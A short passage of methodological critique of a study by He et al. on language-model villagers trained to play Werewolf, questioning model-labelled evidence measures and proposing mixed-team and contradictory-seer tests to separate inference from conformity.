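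He et al. describe the trained villagers as checking each other's claims against public evidence. The share of speeches citing specific evidence rose in the training games, from 11% after imitation to 17%. However, a language model labeled the speeches, and when the researchers checked a small sample by hand, only about six of eight labels for evidence and for reasoning about others' minds were correct. A speech can also cite evidence without checking anyone's claims against it.

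Two changes to the test games would help show whether a trained villager plays better because it infers more accurately. Placing one trained villager among teammates from other models would remove any convention that depends on teammates being copies of the same model. Editing the seer's speech so that it reports two different checks for the same night would give the villager a reason to stop following the seer. If the villager still repeated the speech and cast the same vote, its higher win rate would come more from agreement than from working out who was lying.
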